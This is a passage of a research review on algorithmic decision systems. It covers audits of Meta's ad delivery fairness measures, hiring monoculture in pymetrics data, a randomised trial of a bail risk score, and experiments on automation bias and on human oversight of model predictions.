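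In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues identify other gaps in the terms. The terms count impressions, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times is treated as reaching men and women equally. The target also gives every advert the same weight, whatever its size. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of impressions. A platform that exempted only its largest campaigns could therefore meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The evaluation does not show that Meta does this.

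The researchers tested the system in practice by buying 36 pairs of adverts. The two adverts in each pair were identical except that one was labelled as a housing advert, which switches the system on. Variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without the system. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by gender was mostly small even without the system.

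This evidence is a little weaker than it appears, because the researchers could not see the eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts with the system on, so those adverts were bound to look close to the target on average. But the results were consistent and clearly different from those of the adverts without the system, which still suggests that the system works as Meta described.

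Adverts with the system also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it, which is an example of levelling down. The researchers reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, by splitting an advert's budget between groups. However, that method has to treat people openly according to their group, whereas Meta designed its bid-adjusting software not to receive any individual's race or gender.

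Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the hair-product advert's audience without the system, 43 to 44 percent when the advert was labelled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. Three runs of one advert cannot show how the extension works in general, but they give little support to the idea that job applicants now have the protection the settlement gives people looking for a home.

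### Responsibility for a skew nobody intended

Equality bodies in Europe have since ruled on job adverts. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on 18 February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The Clara Wichmann foundation brought the case with Global Witness, a campaign group that had bought test adverts in the Netherlands and five other countries. One of the foundation's lawyers says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the test adverts were for real vacancies and used gender-neutral pictures and wording.

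France's Défenseur des Droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* reports that adverts for mechanics had gone almost exclusively to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women, and that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither body's decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

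Both found *indirect* discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. This concept suits ad delivery software well because, as in American challenges to hiring procedures, the complainant only has to show the unequal result, not that an engineer wanted to exclude women or which weights produced it. Opacity then works against the company, which will struggle to justify a result it cannot explain.

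Advertisers and users also contribute to a skew. The advertiser chooses the picture, budget and goal, rival advertisers bid up the price of some viewers, and users supply the clicks from which the software learns. The case for holding the platform responsible still seems strong, although some philosophers would see a responsibility gap here. An advertiser sees only its own campaign and cannot change the auction, whereas Meta can measure the skew across millions of adverts, and its variance reduction system shows that the company can reduce it. The case is weaker for the period before anyone had discovered the problem, but after Ali and colleagues published their results in 2019, it was hard for Facebook to say that it could not have known.

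American law leaves more room for dispute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what others publish, and a platform may also argue that it only pursued the goal the advertiser chose. Imana and colleagues' 2021 tests bear on that argument, because Facebook's adverts were still skewed when the advertiser asked only for the widest reach.

### What outside auditors cannot see

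Auditors who buy their own adverts can show that a platform's software skews who sees them, but not how common the skew is across ordinary campaigns or how many women would have applied for a job if they had seen the advert. Each test also costs money, nearly $5,000 for the 2021 study of three kinds of job, and researchers have to repeat such tests whenever the software changes.

Official access does not necessarily solve this. Under the settlement, Meta pays an outside firm, Guidehouse, to check its compliance and gives it summary figures for each housing advert, including the number of impressions for each group. Guidehouse can recalculate the variance from those figures, but it runs no test adverts and has limited means of checking them. It also receives no information about costs, so it could not have found that advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people. An audit that combined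 internal records with independent test adverts would find more than an audit that used only one of them.

Automation is making it harder for outsiders to test advertising systems. Meta's Advantage+ tools can treat an advertiser's chosen audience as a suggestion and show the advert to people outside it, and they can generate variations of text and images. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let companies automate adverts completely by the end of 2026, with a business supplying little more than a product picture and a budget. Paired tests depend on holding the advert and the audience fixed, which an auditor can no longer do if software chooses a different picture for each viewer. But a company that also chooses the picture would find it harder to blame the advertiser for the skew it causes.

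### Hidden influence and personal autonomy

Even an advert that reaches men and women equally might wrong the people who see it. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued that some online targeting is manipulation, which they define as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative. Unlike a coerced person, a manipulated person does not know what is happening and believes that the decision was their own, so manipulation threatens personal autonomy.

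They think digital technology makes this easier because platforms collect data that reveal people's weaknesses, can adjust what each person sees, and work through screens that users have stopped noticing. One of their examples is a document from Facebook's Australian office, reported on by The Australian newspaper in 2017, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

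Not all personalised advertising is manipulative. Showing tents to someone who has searched for campsites exploits no weakness. Ordinary advertising also works on feelings, yet few people consider it a serious threat to autonomy. A perfume poster gives nobody a reason to believe that perfume will make them loved, but everyone knows that adverts are trying to sell something, and many know that platforms target them. This defence is less convincing when an advert targets a specific weakness and the viewer does not know it. A man who is trying to stop gambling can prepare himself for a betting poster at the station, but not for an offer that arrives whenever his behaviour suggests that his resolve is low.

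It is less clear whether influence has to be hidden to be manipulative. Someone can openly make a friend feel guilty until the friend gives in. Michael Klenk argued in 2022 that manipulation is better understood as careless influence, in which the manipulator aims to have an effect and does not care whether the influence shows the other person any real reasons. His account fits automated delivery better in one respect. The software may learn that certain people click on betting adverts at two in the morning without any employee identifying a weakness or deciding to exploit it. The company can still be careless if it rewards clicks and never checks what produces them.

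### Do tailored messages persuade more?

Many worries about personalised influence assume that it works better than the ordinary kind, but the evidence from the best-known field test is disputed. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues used Facebook "likes" to find probable extraverts and introverts, and showed them beauty adverts designed for one type or the other. People who saw an advert that matched their personality were about 50 percent more likely to buy something, though only 390 of about 3 million people bought anything. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software, not chance, had determined who within each audience saw each advert. Ali and colleagues later showed that changing an advert's picture changes who sees it, so the matching adverts may have reached people who were already more likely to buy.

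Experiments with language models avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for more than 8,000 people, some tailored to the reader's personal and political characteristics. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a different result in 2025, when 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. That would raise a 40 percent chance to about 55 percent. Without those facts, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform people.

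A much larger experiment suggests that tailoring usually adds little. In December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported on nearly 77,000 British participants who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring shifted opinions by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructing it how to argue increased the effect by up to 27 percent. Models were most persuasive when they supplied many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Because of its size, this study deserves more weight than the debates with 900 people, at least for political opinions.

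Small effects can matter to an advertiser with a large audience. If tailoring raised purchases from 10 to 15 per 100,000 viewers, a campaign reaching 10 million people would make 500 more sales, and none of those buyers could tell that the tailoring had caused their purchase. But extra sales alone do not amount to manipulation, since a tailored advert may just tell people about something they want.

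The experiments also leave Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's central case largely untested, because they mostly tailored messages to personality, demographics or political views, and none targeted people at moments of weakness. An ethics board would be right to refuse a direct test, such as sending betting offers to people who are trying to quit gambling. Platforms could learn a good deal without a new experiment by checking whether people who have searched for help with gambling still receive betting adverts, and how often they click on them late at night.

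## Hiring records and repeated rejection by shared software

Auditors of online advertising had to buy adverts to find out what a platform's software does, but one vendor of hiring software gave researchers four years of its records. With these, the researchers could check whether employers that share a vendor repeatedly reject the same people, as critics of monoculture fear.

### Measuring systemic rejection

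Some applicants will fail everywhere even if employers decide independently, so a count of such people means little by itself. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed dividing the observed rate of systemic rejection by the rate that independent decisions would produce. If everyone applies to the same *k* employers, and the first rejects a share *r*₁ of them, the second *r*₂ and so on, then

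expected rate = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

homogenisation = observed rate / expected rate

Suppose 1,000 people apply to three employers that reject 40, 50 and 60 percent of them. If the decisions were independent, all three employers would reject about 120 people (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000). If they actually all reject 180, the homogenisation is 1.5 (180 ÷ 120). When people apply to different employers, researchers calculate the expected rate for each applicant and take the average.

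The measure counts someone with nine rejections and one acceptance as a success. Bommasani and colleagues chose this strict test because they think the harm has a threshold. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that members of a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. Being rejected for one job does not prevent that, but exclusion from all work does. They accept that losing most opportunities may sometimes be enough to cause this harm.

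A value above 1 shows that rejections cluster on the same people, but it doesn't show that shared software caused the clustering. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are strong and half are weak, and each of three employers independently rejects 20 percent of the strong and 80 percent of the weak. Each employer then rejects half of all applicants, so the expected number with three rejections is 125. The actual number would be about 260, nearly all of them weak, because each employer can recognise weak applicants, even though the employers share no software.

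### Earlier experiments on shared data and commercial models

The 2022 experiments tested whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people. In one, Bommasani and colleagues used American census records to train three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or on records of different people from the same population. Across several datasets, error rates were almost the same either way, but sharing records generally produced more people whom every model got wrong. The pattern had exceptions and faded as the datasets grew. It was also much weaker when the researchers compared racial groups instead of individuals, so an audit by race could have missed it.

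Sharing a model had less predictable effects. Developers often adapt a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, to a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues expected systems adapted from the same foundation model to fail the same people more often than systems trained separately. However, the adapted systems did so less often when the task was to tell whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or a necklace. The researchers suspect that the separately trained systems all learned the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that the foundation model's broader training helped the adapted systems avoid them. If so, knowing that two employers use the same underlying model is not enough to predict how often they will reject the same people.

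A year later, several of the same researchers examined nine commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). Three systems recognised spoken commands, three judged emotions from faces and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On one set of spoken digits, the three speech systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood the same recording 2.7 percent of the time, but this happened 12.9 percent of the time, nearly five times as often. Shared failures exceeded the expected rate on all eleven datasets.

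Improving one system did little to reduce the errors that all three shared. Cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27 percent of the system's earlier errors but, on average, only about 10 percent of its corrections. In one year, Amazon's system for judging texts corrected its judgments of 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors already got wrong.

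Some of this clustering probably came from hard cases, as in the example of strong and weak applicants. Toups and colleagues calculated that hard cases alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. They could not test whether the companies' systems shared data or components, because the companies disclose too little.

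They also compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did. Replacing people with software therefore does not necessarily make failures more uniform. But both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected for the darkest skin, and slightly less often than expected for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

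### How pymetrics scored three million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), unlike these experiments, uses real job applications. The vendor pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information but not to veto the findings.

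The process worked like this:

1. An applicant played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. In one, players pop balloons.
2. For each client's model, pymetrics used the games of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of good candidates, and random profiles from its database as examples of everyone else.
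3. The model gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, 58.2 percent of a position's applicants received one.
4. The employer decided whom to interview. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so the researchers assume that a person without a recommendation was very likely out.

If the applicant applied for another pymetrics position within 330 days, pymetrics reused the stored results. The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applied to both employers in such a pair would get the same score twice, even though the applications would seem to be separate chances.

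Few people were in that situation, so these 42 models explain little of the overall pattern. More often, several different models assessed an applicant using the same stored games. Such models can still reject the same person if they give similar weight to the same behaviour.

### How often applicants failed everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected half its applicants, slightly more than the average rejection rate, independent decisions would produce rates of about 6 percent and 0.1 percent. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and found more systemic rejection than independence predicts, however many positions people had applied to.

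The 4 percent figure needs careful interpretation because it describes only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, while 84 percent of applicants applied only once. Those who kept applying may have done so because they kept being rejected, which would raise the rate even if every decision were independent. The figure also counts positions rather than employers, and pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so some of these people may have been assessed by the same model several times at one company.

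A simulation avoids most of these problems. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored games through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. But people don't apply to 495 jobs, so a real applicant could still be rejected everywhere they apply.

To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers limited each person to models connected to their own applications. If Maria applied to a bank, and another applicant to that bank also applied to an insurer, the insurer's model joined Maria's list. The lists averaged 145 models. The researchers then drew models at random from each list and calculated the share of people rejected by every model drawn. It took 25 applications for that share to fall below 0.1 percent, whereas 10 would have been enough if decisions were independent. Even then,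 the applicant would have secured only one recommendation, not an interview.

This is better evidence of clustering than the 21 people, but the cause is still uncertain. The models may all arbitrarily penalize certain ways of playing, or some people may lack traits that many employers have good reason to want. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance at work.

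The 2026 researchers compared their pymetrics results with an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Rates of systemic rejection in that experiment were close to those expected if the companies had decided independently. For example, 28.9 percent of the invented applicants with four applications heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 33.3 percent, and the differences overall were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the extra clustering at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised software.

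The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their résumés equally appealing, to isolate the effects of traits such as race and sex. This removed the difference between strong and weak applicants in the earlier example, so even employers with excellent judgment would have had little reason to agree about whom to reject. Real applicants do differ, so a fair comparison would follow real people through firms that do not share a vendor.

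### Why the vendor's own audit found no adverse impact

American regulators use a rule of thumb for hiring procedures called the *four-fifths rule*. A group suffers *adverse impact* if its selection rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Pymetrics passed this test overall. Its models recommended 52.5 percent of black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had earlier pooled results in the same way and found no adverse impact. But the rule is meant to assess an employer's selection for a particular job, and pooling can hide the results for individual jobs. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

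| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the test, in opposite directions, but their combined total is exactly balanced. The vendor's favorable treatment of black applicants at the warehouse does not help a black applicant who wanted to work in finance.

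When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6 percent. These positions received more than a quarter of all applications from black people. If black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded. The researchers found adverse impact against Asian applicants at 5.3 percent of positions, with a shortfall of 29,320 applications. These percentages come from a test made stricter because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. Without that correction, 17.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact against black applicants.

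Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the data roughly fit this pattern, in which a group does well in warehouse jobs and badly in finance. But only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so large disparities seldom cancelled out as neatly as in the table. Dilution by jobs without a disparity probably mattered more. If 30 percent of black and 50 percent of white applicants are recommended for one job, and 50 percent of both groups are recommended for nine other jobs of the same size, the pooled ratio is 0.96.

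These results are surprising for a company that tried to prevent bias. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the company's stated policy of testing each model against the four-fifths rule before use and retraining it if necessary. A model that passes on a test sample can still fail with the people who apply for a particular job. The games contain no questions about race, but Bana suspects that some behaviour in them acts as a proxy for it. For instance, someone who has been poor may play a game about risk more cautiously. She adds that the models learn from a company's current employees, who may not be diverse. The study contains no causal evidence for either explanation.

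About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, which leaves some doubt about the exact percentages. Many also lived outside the United States, so the figures are not a count of violations of American law. They are still strong evidence against relying on pooled audits. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 to regulate hiring software, requires a bias audit, but in its guidance the city appears to tell auditors to pool data from different employers.

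The federal government, meanwhile, now opposes the idea behind the rule, that a procedure can be unlawful because of its effects alone. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of this kind of liability. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that enforcing this liability contradicts Title VII, the main law against discrimination at work.

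### Recommendations and jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply to critics of monoculture that the number of jobs is fixed. If pymetrics had recommended all 21 people with ten rejections, some of them might have found work, but each would have taken a job that went to someone else. This reply cannot be refuted from these records, because they cover recommendations but not hiring.

The data do cast doubt on that reply's assumption that firms work down a complete ranking. At pymetrics, the average position had about 1,400 recommended applicants. A recruiter with that many seldom needs to look below the cutoff, so people below it do not move up when others find jobs. The fixed number of jobs keeps total hiring from falling, but that does little to help someone below every firm's cutoff.

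Such a person may also lose less than the word "exclusion" suggests. If an employer hires 14 of its 1,400 recommended applicants, each has on average a 1 percent chance of being hired. Ten such recommendations would give someone about a 10 percent chance of at least one offer. That chance is worth having, but most people with ten recommendations would still get no offer.

The 330-day rule raises a different objection, that it limits people's ability to improve their own prospects. Hedden and Raghavan consider the worry that applicants cannot learn from a rejection if one firm passes their score to the next. They reply that this is a caricature of monoculture, and that a better system would respond to things people can change, such as their education. But pymetrics came fairly close to the caricature, since an applicant who took an accounting course after the first rejection would have had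 the same stored games for the rest of the year.

To find out whether shared software keeps people out of work, researchers would need to know who was finally hired, how long the others stayed unemployed and how well those hired did their jobs. They would also need to compare cities with similar labour markets, chosen at random so that all participating employers used one vendor in some cities and several vendors in others. They would need to compare whole cities because, in an experiment on individual applicants, they could count a job that went to a different person as an extra job. If unemployment were the same in both sets of cities but different people were out of work, Hedden and Raghavan would be right about the total, and the remaining dispute would be whether the shared system had excluded better workers.

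A single employer could answer part of the question more easily. Bana recommends letting a random group of applicants past the software and seeing how they do. If those with low scores worked as well as the rest, the employer would know that its software was rejecting people for no good reason.

### What applicants cannot see

An applicant rejected by ten employers cannot tell whether each one judged them separately or the same software judgment was repeated ten times. Employers seldom say which vendor they use, and none of them sees the others' decisions. Kyle Behm learned the result of his personality test only through a friend. Nobody can use official statistics to follow one person from firm to firm, because the annual figures that large American employers report on their staff are anonymous totals.

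Vendors are often the only ones with records that would reveal the pattern, and they have little reason to share them. A Brookings article on 18 vendors of hiring assessments found that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment after the 2026 study appeared. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

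Lawsuits may open some of the records sooner, because a court can order a vendor to hand over what researchers can only request. Mills describes one against the vendor Eightfold that tests whether undisclosed applicant scores fall under the American law on consumer reports. In another, an applicant says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers even considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that the court will hold a class-action hearing in March 2027.

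## Experiments on people who use or supervise automated decisions

Courts, employers and armies often answer objections to automated decisions by promising to keep a person in charge. This helps only if that person catches the software's mistakes and leaves its correct results alone. Audits like ProPublica's can't establish whether people do this, because they test the score and not how judges use it. To find out, researchers have to observe what people do with a recommendation, and preferably compare them with people who did not receive one.

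### A randomised trial of bail decisions

The best comparison comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner, whom most of the research papers call the judge, holds a short hearing and chooses between two main options. A *signature bond* releases people who sign a promise to return to court, while *cash bail* requires them to deposit money first. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how they tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, improves this choice:

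1. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case from the person's age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags some people as a risk for violence. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.
2. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, they did not.
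3. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.
4. The researchers then checked who missed court or committed a new crime.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first results cover 1,891 people from its first twelve months.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
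|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, so seeing the score did not change how often the judge required cash bail, but it slightly changed who had to pay it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) estimate that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it. The judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of those cases, usually to be more lenient.

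They also asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the score. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens in cases with and without the score. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, so if the share who get a signature bond rises by one point, the share who get unnecessary bail must fall by one point.

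In the table, the share who correctly got a signature bond is 0.7 points higher with the score, and the share who got one and then committed a crime is 1.1 points lower. The judge's overall error rate is therefore about 1.8 points lower, but chance could easily produce a difference that small in groups of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the facts of each case, find no significant improvement.

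The county never let the score decide by itself, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could estimate a range for how well it would have done alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that automatically following the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. Much of this difference probably comes from the formula's lower threshold for cash bail. In the group without printouts, the formula recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people, and the judge demanded it from 25 percent. The researchers found no clear reduction in missed offenders, although a stricter policy would be expected to produce one. For missed court dates, their results favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive.

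They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. The model lacked the police officer's account, which the judge had. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for the whole trial. The score had a clearer effect on decisions about people it rated as risky. Among those with a 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But across the whole trial, 28 percent of people whose commissioner saw the score committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference well within chance. The researchers also found no significant difference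 in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

The researchers offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict behaviour well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail hardly affects what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even perfect advice could have changed the behaviour of only that 5 percent. The trial is strong evidence that this score achieved little in this county, but weaker evidence about decisions with larger effects, such as whether to hold someone in jail with no option of paying to get out. It may also understate the score's influence, because the same officials decided cases with and without the printouts, and could have learned from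 the printouts what to look for in the other cases.

### When judges and lawyers ignore the software

Evidence from other states is observational. Nobody assigned the scores at random, so something else may have caused the changes. In 2018 Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Supporters had hoped for much more, since such tools were supposed to standardise decisions and reserve detention for the most dangerous people (American Judges Association, *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?*, 2018).

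In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. Judges responded to the scores, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. One reason is that judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, particularly by being lenient to young defendants, whom the score rated as risky. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, the largest change was a higher relative rate of incarceration for defendants under 23.

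Not all of these departures are errors. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame for a crime than a 40-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to commit another. The score measures only the risk of reoffending, so a judge who also cares about blame has a good reason to depart from it. Too little reliance on a score is therefore harder to identify, because it depends on what the judge is trying to achieve.

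Judges in Pennsylvania seem to have rejected their sentencing tool almost completely. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other officials, in which judges called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The state had adopted it to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison, despite public criticism that it would worsen racial bias. If judges ignore the tool, it can do little to help them find candidates or to worsen bias. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

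Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicts the sentence a client is likely to receive. The lawyers had said they were interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so rarely that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences. In interviews, some lawyers said they distrusted a program that lacked information they had about the case. Others were reluctant to change how they worked or doubted that the software would help. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust.

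The lawyers' distrust was partly reasonable. A lawyer may know that the judge is unusually harsh on burglars, and a program that lacks this information could be wrong in that case even if it is more accurate on average. But the lawyers could have combined the program's estimate with what they knew, and most never looked at it. The experiment also shows that asking professionals whether they would like a tool is a poor way to predict whether they will use it.

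### Automation bias in national security tasks

Other research suggests that people rely on software too much. People show *automation bias* when they make errors of *omission*, failing to act because the system gave no alert, or errors of *commission*, acting on bad advice. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from software, is called *algorithm aversion*. Military accidents have involved both. In 2003 an automated system for identifying aircraft contributed to two American Patriot missile accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

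In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested these tendencies in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first identified an aircraft in a military scenario, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. This design shows when people abandon a correct answer because of bad advice and when they keep a wrong answer despite good advice.

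The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and whether the scenario described the adviser as highly competent. If the pattern is right, a short introduction to AI could make some staff worse at overseeing it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different levels of knowledge may also have differed in other ways, such as education or confidence.

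Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to do this task differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared 236 of them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets, however, were less prone to both kinds of error and relied on the algorithm more appropriately.

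This is encouraging for training, but it is weak evidence that training caused the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The researchers also surveyed the cadets nearly two years after publishing the results for the public. In between, many people gained experience with chatbots, so members of the public might also have done better by 2025. Neither group faced real danger or a combat deadline.

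Better software does not necessarily solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because someone who checks 1,000 recommendations and finds one mistake learns that checking is mostly a waste of time. As the software improves, it may make fewer mistakes in total, but the person checking its work is more likely to miss those that remain.

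### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested whether interpretable models are easier to oversee, since a person who can follow the calculation might also see where it goes wrong. Online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model weighted each fact, such as floor area or the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its prediction. The model used two facts for some participants and eight for others. Everyone practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more, at least one of which was so unusual that the model got its price badly wrong.

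In an experiment using a model that made predictions about apartments, people who saw a simple, transparent model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also less likely to correct its large mistakes about an unusual apartment than people who could not see how the model worked. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In a later experiment, people corrected such mistakes more when a message pointed out what was unusual about the apartment.

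The result casts doubt on the assumption that transparency helps people supervise a system, but part of Rudin's case for interpretable models still stands. Someone estimating apartment prices in an online survey has little reason to study the model's weights, whereas a defendant whose sentence depends on a score may have a lawyer and several weeks to find an error.

### People and AI compared with either alone

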